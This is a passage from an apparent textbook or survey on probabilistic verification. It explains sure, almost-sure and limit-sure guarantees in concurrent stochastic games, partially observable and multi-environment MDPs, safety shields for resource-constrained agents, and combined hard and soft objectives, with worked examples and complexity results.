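In a *concurrent* game, both sides choose a move at the same time, and the two moves together determine the next state. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game called hide-or-run, adapted from earlier work. A runner hiding behind a small hill wants to get home, and a thrower has one snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs while the thrower waits or throws.

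| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | both stay where they are | the runner is safe and then gets home |
| Runner runs | the runner gets home | the snowball hits the runner |

If the thrower had to move first, the runner could hide from every throw and run otherwise, and would surely get home. If the runner had to move first, the thrower could throw whenever the runner ran and wait as long as the runner hid, so the probability of getting home would be zero. When both move at the same time, the runner's guarantee lies between these two.

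Suppose the runner tosses a biased coin in every round and runs with probability ε. The snowball can hit the runner only in the round in which the thrower uses it. If that is round *n*, the runner must have hidden in all *n* − 1 earlier rounds and run in this one, which has probability

ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

The runner is hit with probability at most ε and gets home in every other case, so the runner gets home with probability at least 1 − ε. This bound also holds if the thrower randomises, because the runner's chance of success is then an average over different values of *n*. If the thrower never throws, the runner gets home with probability one. With ε = 0.1, the runner succeeds with probability 0.9 if the throw comes in the first round, 0.91 in the second and about 0.96 in the tenth.

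The runner can bring the probability of success as close to one as desired by making ε small enough. But if the thrower keeps waiting, the runner stays behind the hill for 1/ε rounds on average, so reducing the risk from one in a hundred to one in a thousand makes this wait ten times as long.

No strategy gets the runner home with probability one. If the runner never runs while the thrower waits, the thrower can wait forever and the runner stays behind the hill. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability, and a thrower who throws in that round hits the runner with that probability. So the runner can get home limit-surely but not almost surely.

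### A thrower who counts the rounds

This argument picks a different thrower for each runner. De Alfaro and colleagues also construct a single throwing strategy that keeps every runner below probability one. In a slightly simplified form, the thrower waits in round *n* with probability 2^(−1/2ⁿ) and throws otherwise. The chance of a throw is about 0.29 in the first round, 0.16 in the second and 0.08 in the third. The probability of waiting for ever is

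2^(−1/2) × 2^(−1/4) × 2^(−1/8) × … = 2^(−1) = 1/2.

A runner who never runs stays behind the hill with probability 1/2. A runner who might run at some point could be hit, because the thrower may throw in any round. But a runner who hides for nine rounds and runs in the tenth has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being hit, so this thrower does not prevent limit-sure success.

The thrower has to count the rounds, so finite memory is not enough. While nothing happens, a thrower with finite memory eventually repeats the same cycle of throwing probabilities. The runner can hide in every round where a throw is possible and run in any other. If the cycle contains a round with no chance of a throw, the runner gets home in that round at the latest. Otherwise, the thrower eventually throws with probability one, and the hiding runner gets home. The proof for turn-based games fails here because it relies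 on an opponent who can block the controller without memory.

A player can sometimes win with probability one even when moves are simultaneous. In another game from the same paper, left-or-right, one player throws snowballs at the left or right window of a house while the other stands behind one of them. Any fixed sequence of throws can miss for ever. If the thrower instead chooses the window by tossing a fair coin each time, every throw hits with probability 1/2, so a hit eventually occurs with probability one. This works because the thrower can try again after a miss, whereas a mistimed run ends the runner's chances.

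### How an algorithm detects limit-sure success

Risks are acceptable for a limit-sure promise if they are small compared with the chance of making progress. The algorithm by de Alfaro and colleagues tests this by labelling the moves in a state. For the runner behind the hill, it works as follows.

1. *Hide* gets label 0, because it carries no risk whatever the thrower does.
2. *Throw* gets label 0, because the runner gets away from the hill if it meets *hide*, which already has a label.
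3. *Run* gets label 1, because it is risky only against *throw*, which already has a label.
4. *Wait* gets label 1, because the runner gets away if it meets *run*.

All the thrower's moves now have labels, so the runner can escape limit-surely. The labels also give the runner's strategy. The runner plays each move with label *k* > 0 with probability ε*ᵏ* and divides the remaining probability equally among the moves with label 0, which here means running with probability ε. The almost-sure algorithm allows no risk and stops after step 2, when *wait* has no label, so the runner cannot escape almost surely.

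The algorithm solves a whole game with a nested loop, like the one for the ledge, that applies this test to every state. The results of de Alfaro and colleagues for concurrent reachability can be compared with one another.

| | Surely | Almost surely | Limit-surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time in the size of the game | linear | quadratic | quadratic |
| What the controller needs | neither memory nor coin tosses | coin tosses | coin tosses, with a different bias for each ε |
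| What the opponent needs to block it | no memory | a count of the rounds | no memory |
| Time to the target | bounded | bounded on average | no bound, even on average |

The last entry applies when the controller cannot also reach the target almost surely.

In larger games, a limit-sure strategy can need extremely small probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) describes this with the *patience* of a strategy, which is one divided by its smallest positive probability. Near-optimal memoryless strategies can need a patience that is doubly exponential in the size of the game. For *n* = 10, 2^(−2ⁿ) is already below 10⁻³⁰⁸. A controller that makes such a move once in 10³⁰⁸ rounds meets its guarantee only in theory, and writing down the probability takes exponential space.

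The *value* of a game, the highest probability that the controller can guarantee or approach, is also harder to compute than the yes-or-no answers. For turn-based games, the polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai reported is enough to compute it. For concurrent games, Asadi and Chatterjee proved that an approximate value always has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. Deciding whether the value reaches an exact threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

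The value can also fall sharply when the model changes a little. In *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) make the ground slippery, so that a runner who runs while the thrower waits gets home, stays in place or falls and gets wet, with probability 1/3 each. The value drops from 1 to 1/2, because if the thrower never throws, the runner is as likely to fall as to get home. A runner who tosses a fair coin in every round to choose between running and hiding attains 1/2 exactly, although Grobelna and colleagues state that the runner can only approach it. If the thrower throws, this runner is hiding, and so safe, with probability 1/2. If the thrower never throws, the runner gets home with probability 1/2.

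### When the snowball must never hit

If we add the safety constraint that the snowball must surely not hit the runner, pruning removes *run*, which may lead to a hit, and leaves only *hide*. The runner then never gets home if the thrower waits for ever, so none of the promises about getting home remains, not even the one with positive probability. Requiring safety only almost surely would not help, because sure and almost-sure safety are equivalent.

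Forbidding any risk of a hit thus lowers the runner's highest achievable probability of getting home from arbitrarily close to one to zero. If the constraint instead allows a hit with probability up to ε, the runner can get home with probability 1 − ε, for any ε > 0. Raising the tolerated risk from zero to one in a million can therefore make an unreachable goal almost certain to be reached, though reaching it may take a long time.

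Limit-sure promises also need more careful wording than almost-sure ones, because the strict and joint readings of a constrained goal agree for almost-sure promises but can differ for limit-sure ones. Under the joint reading, the runner must be both unhit and home with probability at least 1 − ε, which is possible for every ε. Under the strict reading, every run must be safe, and the runner can promise nothing.

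If the thrower instead throws at random, with probability 1/2 in every round, the runner can hide until the snowball is gone and then run home. This strategy is safe on every run and gets the runner home with probability one. Replacing an opponent with a fixed probability can therefore make an almost-sure promise possible in a game where the safety constraint had ruled out any promise.

A team of controllers can face the same problem because its members toss coins separately. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots at a narrow guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. A robot that crosses alone gets through unless the guard scans it, and if it is scanned, the team may try again. The robots break if both cross in the same round.

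With a shared coin, the robots can decide at random which one crosses. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the guard does, so the team gets through almost surely and never breaks a robot. With separate coins, each robot can cross with probability ε. In each round, one robot then gets through with probability ε(1 − ε) and both break with probability ε², so the team eventually succeeds with probability 1 − ε.

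If the robots must surely not break, flipping separate coins does not help them. At most one robot may have any chance of crossing in each round, so a guard who knows the team's strategy can scan that robot every time.

| Game | Best promise without the constraint | Best promise with it |
|---|---|---|
| Runner against the thrower | limit-surely | none |
| Runner against random throws | almost surely | almost surely |
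| Two robots with a shared coin | almost surely | almost surely |
| Two robots with separate coins | limit-surely | none |

Separate coins also make the computation harder. Brice and colleagues prove that deciding whether a team with separate coins can reach a target limit-surely is NP-complete. A team with a shared coin counts as a single player, and the problem can then be solved in polynomial time.

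### Several promises at once

Designers often want to combine promises, for example to reach one place almost surely and another with positive probability. Graf and colleagues study such combinations in turn-based games with chance. They ask how hard it is to decide whether the controller can succeed, and whether the game is *determined*. In a determined game, either the controller has a strategy that succeeds against every opponent strategy, or the opponent has a single strategy that defeats every controller strategy.

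A game with the same moves as one of their examples can show both possible answers. The controller is a buyer who either inspects an order, which ends the game, or trusts the supplier. The supplier is the opponent and, if trusted, sends either good or bad products.

Suppose the buyer wants a positive probability of inspecting and a positive probability of trusting. Neither choice alone meets both goals, but the buyer can win by tossing a coin to choose between them. If the buyer instead wants a positive probability of inspecting and a positive probability of receiving bad goods, the supplier can win by always sending good ones, whatever the buyer does.

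The same reasoning applies to every list of positive-probability goals joined by "and". If the controller has a strategy for each goal separately, it can pick one of these strategies at random at the start, and each goal keeps a positive probability. If it lacks a strategy for some goal, the opponent can block that goal, so the controller can't guarantee the whole list.

This shortcut does not work for almost-sure goals, because a strategy picked for one goal might prevent another from being met. Graf and colleagues use three steps to handle several almost-sure targets and one target to reach with positive probability.

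1. Add to each state a record of which targets the run has already visited.
2. Keep only the states from which the controller can still visit all the almost-sure targets with probability one.
3. Let the controller make the moves of chance as well, and check whether it can now surely reach the remaining target.

The third step is correct because a positive probability requires only one lucky series of random outcomes against each opponent. If the outcomes are unlucky, the controller can still keep its almost-sure promises from the state the run has reached. With several positive-probability goals, the controller solves the problem for each one and again picks a strategy at random at the start. A safety constraint only requires pruning the game first.

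The first step increases the number of states exponentially, but a search can follow one path at a time, and no path needs to be long. The search therefore needs only polynomial memory. The problem is PSPACE-complete, as is the problem of visiting several places almost surely in an MDP.

The strict positive-probability promise, to stay safe on every run and reach the target on some, is one of these combinations, so it is determined in a turn-based game. It is not determined in hide-or-run, where the players move simultaneously. The runner cannot keep the promise against every thrower, yet no single thrower defeats every runner. If the thrower ever throws with positive probability, a runner who always hides is safe and may get home. If the thrower never throws, the runner can run home at once.

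Mixing "and" with "or" in a goal can destroy determinacy even when the sides take turns. Suppose the buyer wants inspections to match the supplier's conduct, meaning that either good goods arrive almost surely, or an inspection and bad goods each have positive probability.

| | Supplier always sends good goods | Supplier sometimes sends bad goods |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer never inspects | goal met | goal missed |
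| Buyer sometimes inspects | goal missed | goal met |

A buyer who always inspects misses the goal in both columns, because no goods arrive. Each row contains a miss, so the buyer has no winning strategy. Each column contains a success, so the supplier has none either. Tossing a coin does not help the buyer, because it leads to the second row. Neither side has a winning strategy because the goal depends on the probabilities that the two strategies produce together, not on whether individual runs succeed, so whoever has to commit first loses.

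Such combinations arise when engineers verify a component under assumptions about its environment. The requirement "if the environment satisfies the assumption, the component satisfies the guarantee" is an "or": it holds if the assumption fails or the guarantee is met. When no design meets the requirement, the engineer may find a different counterexample for each design, but no single environment that makes every design fail.

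Graf and colleagues also prove that these mixed combinations are NEXPTIME-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve by guessing an exponentially long answer and checking it in exponential time. Their proof encodes logical formulas in which each of the controller's variables may depend only on certain variables of the opponent. The game has one branch for each of the controller's variables, and chance first picks a branch. In that branch, the opponent sets the permitted variables, the controller then sets its own, and the remaining variables are set last, so the controller decides without seeing the forbidden information. The goal compares the probabilities across all branches and penalises any player who gives the same variable different values in different branches.

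The buyer's game uses "or" to join an almost-sure goal to positive-probability goals. If all the goals are of one kind, a game with any mixture of "and" and "or" is still determined, and deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete. If the mixture combines almost-sure goals with targets to reach with positive probability, the controller needs to remember only which states it has visited, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists once the mixture may also include staying safe for ever with positive probability. Remembering the visited states is no longer enough in that case. A controller that leaves a safe state with probability 1/*k* in round *k* = 2, 3, 4, … eventually leaves it with probability 1. If it uses probability 1/*k*² instead, it stays for ever with probability 1/2, even though both strategies allow the same moves.

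## An agent that cannot see its exact state

In every model so far, the controller knew its current state. Real sensors often give less information. A robot may recognise that it is in a corridor without knowing which one, and the same action can be safe in one corridor and fatal in another.

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which each state has an observation, and the controller sees the observation instead of the state. A strategy may use the whole history of actions and observations, but not the states themselves. The model also covers noisy sensors, because a designer can split a state into several copies, one for each possible reading.

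### Two cells that look alike

In this constructed example, a robot moves in a grid with seven cells.

```
      u           v
x     l     g     r     x
```

The dock *g* is in the middle of the lower row, with a pit *x* at each end. The robot starts in *l* or *r*, with probability 1/2 each. Both cells have a grey floor, so the robot cannot tell them apart. The action *east* takes the robot from *l* to the dock but from *r* into a pit, and *west* does the opposite. The robot can also *wait*.

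If the robot can see its exact state, it surely reaches the dock in one step. If it cannot, and there is no upper row, both moves risk a pit. Only *wait* is safe, so under the safety constraint the controller cannot guarantee reaching the dock surely, almost surely or even with positive probability. A robot that always goes east satisfies only the joint reading, because it reaches the dock half the time and falls into a pit the other half.

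The upper row restores the almost-sure guarantee. The action *north* sends the robot up a slippery ramp, from *l* to *u* or from *r* to *v*. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and otherwise the robot slides back. The floor is red in *u* and blue in *v*, and *south* leads back down. The robot repeats *north* until it sees a colour, comes down, and then goes east after red or west after blue. It never enters a pit, and it reaches the dock with probability one, after four steps on average. No fixed number of steps is enough for every run, because the ramp may fail any number of times. If the ramp never failed, the robot would surely dock in three steps.

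This strategy needs memory. On the same grey floor, the robot has to go north at first and later east or west.

### Keeping track of the possible states

The robot has to remember its *belief support*, the set of states it could be in given its history. After each action, the controller collects all possible successors of the states in the set and keeps those that match the new observation. The table shows the moves that matter in the grid.

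| Possible states | Action | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {*l*, *r*} | *east* or *west* | {*g*} or {*x*} |
| {*l*, *r*} | *north* | {*u*}, {*v*} or {*l*, *r*} |
| {*u*} | *south* | {*l*} |
| {*v*} | *south* | {*r*} |
| {*l*} | *east* | {*g*} |
| {*r*} | *west* | {*g*} |

A controller could also track how likely each state is. This probability distribution is its *belief*. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) points out that the exact probabilities don't matter when the goal is to reach a target almost surely while avoiding bad states. A strategy's probability of success is the average of its success probabilities from each possible state, weighted by the belief. This average is one only if the strategy succeeds with probability one from every possible state, and then it is one for any other weights on those states.

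Ruling out a possible state therefore never removes a guarantee, but merging two supports can, because the controller then needs a single strategy that works from every state in the merged set. Without the ramp, the robot can dock safely from {*l*} and from {*r*}, but not from {*l*, *r*}.

The algorithm is the nested loop from the ledge, applied to supports. As there, the target states are absorbing.

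```
ALMOST-SURE REACHABILITY WITH HIDDEN STATES
W := all supports that contain no bad state
repeat
    call an action of a support B in W allowed if every support
        that may follow B under this action is in W
    remove from W every support B that contains a state s
        from which no sequence of allowed actions
        can take the robot to the target
until W no longer changes
return W
```

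To test a state *s* in a support *B*, the algorithm searches a graph in which each node pairs a true state with a support. If the test fails, the loop correctly removes *B*, because the robot may actually be in *s*.

If every test succeeds, the controller can choose at random among the allowed actions of its current support, which gives every path a positive probability. It cannot simply follow a shortest path, because two possible states may need different actions. Since there are finitely many pairs, the block argument from the bridging lemma shows that the robot reaches the target with probability one.

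### Every possible state needs its own path

Suppose a wall blocks the ramp from *r* to *v*, so the robot always slides back to *r* when it climbs. The robot cannot tell that it is on the blocked ramp, since a slip on the other ramp looks the same. In the graph of supports, {*l*, *r*} still has a path to the dock, through {*u*} and {*l*}. But if the robot is in *r*, it can climb forever without reaching the dock. The algorithm above removes {*l*, *r*} because *r* has no path to the dock.

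An algorithm that looked only at paths between supports would wrongly output that the agent is guaranteed to reach the dock. Junges and colleagues describe the problem as almost-sure reachability in an MDP whose states are the supports. This description has the same flaw, although their main algorithm avoids it. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) uses a similar example to show that relying on the graph of supports also leads to wrong answers about staying safe with positive probability.

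With the blocked ramp, the controller can still guarantee that it stays safe on every run and reaches the dock with positive probability. If it only climbs from the grey floor until it sees red, it docks with probability 1/2.

The robot can do much better by accepting a small risk. Suppose it tries the ramp *k* times and goes west if every attempt fails. It falls only if it started in *l* and slipped *k* times, which has probability 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, or about 1 in 2,000 for *k* = 10. The robot can therefore dock limit-surely, but not almost surely. These two guarantees coincide in fully observable MDPs but differ here, even without an opponent, because repeated failures make *l* less and less likely without ruling it out. After ten slips, the probability of being in *l* is 1/1025, but the support is still {*l*, *r*}.

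### How much the missing sight costs

A set of *k* states that look alike has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets, so the graph of supports can be exponentially larger than the model. Sometimes the agent does need that much memory. In a construction by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, the agent starts on a random one of several loops whose lengths are different prime numbers, and it cannot see which loop it is on or its position there. Each *tick* moves it one place forward. A second action leads to the goal from the last place of a loop, but to a dead end from anywhere else. The agent must therefore wait until it would be in the last place whichever loop it is on. With the ten smallest primes, the loops have 129 places in total, but the agent has to count 6,469,693,230 ticks. Choosing actions at random does not reduce the memory it needs.

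The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether a suitable strategy exists. With full sight, every one of these questions has a polynomial-time algorithm.

| Goal | With positive probability | Almost surely |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachability | NLOGSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Co-Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
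| Parity | undecidable | undecidable |

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger completed this table, building on earlier undecidability proofs. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) lists the same ten entries. An EXPTIME-complete problem is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. An NLOGSPACE-complete problem is as easy as finding a path in a graph. No algorithm solves an undecidable problem correctly for every model.

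It remains decidable whether a controller can give a sure guarantee. As before, the random choices can be treated as an adversary's moves. If the goal depends only on what the controller observes, this gives a perfect-information game on the graph of supports, the sets of states the system could be in. The game is solvable in exponential time.

Reaching a target with positive probability is easy because the controller can ignore its sensors. If the model's graph has any path to the target, an agent that picks every action at random follows it with positive probability. In the grid, such a robot sometimes docks and sometimes falls.

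A sure safety constraint removes this shortcut. If the agent starts on the target, then staying safe on every run and reaching the target with positive probability only requires staying safe. Deciding whether the agent can do that is EXPTIME-complete, so the combined problem is at least as hard. It is no harder, because an algorithm can first prune the graph of supports to enforce safety and then look for a path to any support that contains a target state. Enforcing safety took only linear time on the ledge, but it is the hard part here.

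Some of the other entries follow from the same two ideas. For a Büchi goal, the controller can renew the almost-sure guarantee after each visit to the target, so tracking the support is enough. For a co-Büchi goal with positive probability, the controller needs a positive chance of reaching some state from which it could surely avoid the marked states for ever. It then bets that it is in that state and acts accordingly.

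The undecidable entries allow strategies whose mistakes become rarer over time. Suppose that after each visit to the dock, someone puts the robot back in *l* or *r* at random, and that the ramp at *r* is still blocked. If the robot tries the ramp once in the first round, twice in the second, and so on, its risk of falling is 1/4 in the first round, then 1/8, 1/16 and so on. It then docks infinitely often with probability (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)… ≈ 0.58. A robot with finite memory can't keep reducing the risk, so with probability one it eventually falls or stops docking. An almost-sure co-Büchi goal allows similar strategies, because if the probabilities of visiting a marked state have a finite sum, the agent makes only finitely many such visits with probability one.

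Whether such strategies exist can depend on whether the controller can bring its chance of success in a single round arbitrarily close to one, which is the limit-sure question. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this question is undecidable for reachability in POMDPs. Approximating the highest probability of success is also undecidable. The limit-sure question remains undecidable under a sure safety constraint, because models without bad states are a special case.

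### Finding safe strategies without listing every support

A *winning region* is a set of supports from which the controller can meet the almost-sure guarantee. Junges and colleagues avoid building the whole graph of supports by computing such regions with a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They extend the solver to handle formulas that include simple comparisons between numbers.

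The solver first looks for a strategy that depends only on the current observation. The formula has variables for the actions the strategy may take at each observation, the states it may reach, and a rank for each of these states. It requires that no bad state is reachable and that every reachable state outside the target has an action that may lead to a lower-ranked state. The ranks belong to states rather than supports, so each possible state must have its own path to the target. The formula therefore correctly rejects the blocked ramp.

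Such simple strategies often do not exist. Junges and colleagues give the example of a maze with three corridors that look alike. An agent has to go down the middle corridor to reach the goal, but up the outer ones because they lead down to traps. The solver therefore starts with places from which a simple strategy works, such as the upper corners of the maze. It then treats these strategies as shortcuts, so an agent in an outer corridor only needs to go up to a corner and follow the strategy from there. Repeating this step enlarges the winning region and combines simple strategies into one with memory.

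The researchers tested the method on six kinds of grid problem, in two sizes or settings each. The table shows one version of each.

| Task | States | Supports | Seconds to a first strategy | Seconds until the region stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collect a valuable rock, avoid dangerous ones | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 | 753 |
| cross a grid with limited fuel | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 3 |
| evade a faster agent | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 | 613 |
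| keep away from patrols | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 | 745 |
| intercept an agent before it escapes | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 11 | 116 |
| find the exit among obstacles | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 | 30 |

The obstacle problem has only 65 states, but it has more supports than the 8,108-state evasion problem because its robot sees almost nothing. The number of states alone is therefore a poor indicator of difficulty.

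For comparison, the researchers gave Storm a compact description of the graph of supports. With limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes, Storm solved none of the six problems in the table and three of the six other versions. An older SAT method requires the user to fix the strategy's memory and maximum path length in advance. With the best settings, which the researchers found by hand, it solved 11 of the 12 problems and was sometimes faster than the new method. With one reasonable setting for all problems, it solved only four.

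The new method can stop before finding the largest winning region, because it only adds strategies of a limited form. Junges and colleagues report that it found the largest region in their benchmarks. Any region it finds is correct, and a learning agent can explore freely inside it.

### One of several known worlds

In the grid, the only thing the robot does not know is which side it started on, and this never changes. A *multi-environment MDP* models this kind of uncertainty as a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of these MDPs is the true environment. The controller sees the current state but not which MDP is the true one, and needs a single strategy that meets its guarantee in all of them.

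Chatterjee and colleagues use two card games to show what the controller can learn. In one, the player must name the card missing from a deck of 52. The player can look at the top card as many times as they like, with a shuffle after each look. They know the answer once they have seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 looks on average, so they win almost surely.

In the other game, someone has added a second copy of one card, and the player has to name the duplicate. The card seen most often is probably the right one, and more looks make this more likely. But every sequence of looks is possible whichever card is the duplicate, so the player can win only limit-surely. If the safety constraint forbids a wrong guess, the player can never guess in this game, but can still win the first game almost surely.

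These problems are easier than general POMDPs because the controller never loses information. Once a transition rules out an environment, that environment stays ruled out, whereas in a general POMDP a robot that knows its position can get lost again. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) uses this property to build a recursive algorithm, which solves a smaller problem with the remaining environments whenever a transition rules one out. The recursion is never deeper than the number of environments, so the algorithm needs only polynomial memory, although the strategy itself may need exponential memory.

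Between two such discoveries, the controller can alternate between strategies. Suppose each environment has a strategy that reaches the target almost surely if that environment is the true one, and all these strategies stay within a common set of *n* good states, whichever environment is true. The controller follows each strategy for *n* steps and then switches to the next. By the block argument, the strategy for the true environment reaches the target during one of its turns with probability one. Chatterjee and colleagues use this argument for parity conditions, with an additional rule for when to stop switching.

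| Question | Full sight | Several known environments | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target almost surely | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Meet a co-Büchi goal almost surely | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Reach a target limit-surely | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Meet a Büchi goal with positive probability | polynomial time | polynomial time | undecidable |

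All the questions in the middle column have polynomial-time algorithms if the number of environments is fixed. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) first showed this for almost-sure parity conditions with two environments. Suilen explains that positive-probability guarantees are easy for any number of environments, because the controller can again pick one of its strategies at random at the start.

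So far, the environments have had no assigned probabilities. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) compares the case where an adversary picks the environment with the case where it is drawn at random from known probabilities. If every environment has a positive probability, the two cases do not differ for almost-sure and limit-sure guarantees, because the average chance of success can be close to one only if the chance is high in every environment.

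For lower probabilities of success, it matters whether chance or an adversary picks the starting cell. Without the ramp, a robot that always goes east docks with probability 1/2 if chance picks the cell, but never docks if an adversary puts it in *r*. Against the adversary, the robot has to toss a coin to guarantee 1/2. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best guarantee against an adversary equals the best average success under the least favourable probabilities.

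Bordais and Raskin also improve the approximation of this guarantee. The algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues needed doubly exponential memory. The 2026 algorithm needs exponential memory, and only polynomial memory if the probabilities in the input are written in unary, as tally marks. It tracks how likely each environment is and drops one when its probability is close to zero, which changes the result by at most that probability. Bordais and Raskin prove that, after enough informative transitions, at least one environment is very likely to be improbable enough to drop.

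The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together, for example when a robot with poor sensors may have one of several known motor faults. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies such models with a fixed number of steps. Deciding whether the controller can guarantee a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, no harder than for a single POMDP with a fixed number of steps. With *n* possible environments, the controller needs to randomise among at most *n* deterministic strategies. The robot without a ramp needs two, one for each direction.

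### A battery and a blurred map

A vehicle that does not know its exact position may not know how much charge it needs to get back to a charger. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) adds hidden states to the consumption MDPs of the delivery vehicle. The agent still knows its charge and whether it is at a charger. It must never run out of charge and must reach a goal almost surely.

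As with the delivery vehicle, it is enough to know the smallest sufficient charge, but now for each support (the set of states the agent could be in) instead of each place. The rule for safe actions has to hold for every state in the support.

To compute these numbers, the researchers build a consumption MDP whose states each pair a support with a *token*, which marks one possible true state. They cannot apply the earlier algorithm directly to this model because it would choose actions based on the token, which the real agent cannot see. In their counterexample, the agent reaches one of two places that look alike but need different actions. The token model has a safe strategy that reaches the goal almost surely, while the real agent may get stuck at a charger.

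To fix this, the algorithm examines every support made up of chargers. If the goal is out of reach for even one position of the token, the algorithm stops counting that support as a charger, whatever the token's position, and recomputes the numbers. Once nothing changes, every position of the token in a support gives the same number, so the agent does not need to see the token. The running time is exponential in the number of states but polynomial in the number of digits of the battery capacity.

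The result is an exact filter on the agent's actions. It blocks every action that could exhaust the battery or make the almost-sure guarantee impossible to meet, and it allows every action that a suitable strategy would use. The researchers combined it with POMCP, a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move.

| Task | States | Seconds to compute the filter | Runs without exhaustion, with / without filter | Runs that reached the goal, with / without filter |
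|---|---|---|---|---|
| underwater vehicle, 8-by-8 grid | 64 | 11 | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% |
| underwater vehicle, 20-by-20 grid | 400 | 494 | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% |
| electric vehicle in Manhattan | 22,434 | 65 | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. The filter for Manhattan took less time than the one for the larger grid, although the Manhattan model has 56 times as many states. The electric vehicle's position is known and only the traffic level (low, medium or peak) is hidden, so each position has at most seven supports. The underwater vehicle's position sensor may report a neighbouring cell, so each reading leaves up to five possible cells.

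In Manhattan, the planner reached the goal slightly more often without the filter, because it could take a quick route with a small risk of running out of charge. With the filter, it reached the goal in only half the runs. The filter always leaves the agent a way to the goal, but it doesn't make the planner take it, and each run ended after a limited number of steps.

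## A hard requirement on the infinite future, joined to a probable goal

Any violation of the safety constraints so far happens after finitely many steps, such as when the robot falls or the battery runs out. Other requirements concern the infinite future, such as servicing a machine infinitely often. A designer may want such a *hard* requirement to hold on every run, and a second, *soft* goal to succeed with probability one or close to it.

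*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) introduced the general idea as *beyond worst-case synthesis*. Its controllers guarantee a required performance in the worst case and also achieve higher expected performance when the environment behaves randomly. The paper studies long-run averages and the cost of reaching a target.

Suppose a courier must arrive within 60 minutes. Walking takes 45 minutes. A tram takes 10 minutes, and every 5 minutes one comes with probability 1/2. A courier who waits up to 15 minutes and then walks if no tram has come is always on time and takes about 23 minutes on average, roughly half as long as walking at once. Waiting for a tram however long it takes averages 20 minutes, but then the courier can't guarantee meeting any deadline.

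The courier's deadline is still a safety constraint. An algorithm can add the time to the state and delete every action that risks a late arrival, as in the ledge example. This method no longer works when the hard requirement has no deadline.

### A requirement that no finite history can break

*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) replaced the performance figures with conditions on what happens infinitely often. Its main example has three states when the random step is written as an action.

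| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *try* | *c* with probability 1/2, *a* with 1/2 |
| *a* | *visit* | *d* |
| *c* | *return* | *a* |
| *d* | *return* | *a* |

For example, a machine may need regular calibration. In *c* it has calibrated itself, which works in half of all attempts. In *d* a technician has calibrated it, which always works but is expensive. The hard requirement is that every run visits *c* or *d* infinitely often. The soft goal is that, with probability one, the run visits *d* only finitely often.

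Pruning removes nothing here. The controller can always call the technician as often as necessary later, so no action makes the hard requirement impossible to meet. But a controller that always chooses *try* can still violate the requirement, because on one possible run every attempt fails and neither *c* nor *d* is ever visited. Deleting *try* would exclude that run, but then the technician would come infinitely often and the soft goal would fail.

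Pruning is still a useful first step in larger models, because some states may have no strategy that surely meets the hard requirement. But the controller also has to use the remaining actions in the right proportions.

### Trying for longer and longer

A suitable strategy works in rounds. In round *k*, the controller tries up to *k* times and calls the technician only if all *k* attempts fail. The round ends as soon as the run visits *c* or *d*. This version of the strategy is from *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*.

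The hard requirement holds surely, because round *k* has at most *k* attempts and always ends with a calibration. Every run therefore has infinitely many rounds and infinitely many calibrations.

For the soft goal, the technician comes in round *k* with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The expected number of visits over the whole infinite run is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The expected number of visits is finite, but it would be infinite if the technician had a positive probability of coming infinitely often. So with probability one the technician comes only finitely often. The probability of any visit after round 10 is less than one in a thousand.

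There is still a run on which every attempt fails and the technician comes in every round. This run meets the hard requirement but not the soft goal, and its probability is zero. No strategy can meet both surely, because if every attempt fails, only the technician can keep the machine calibrated.

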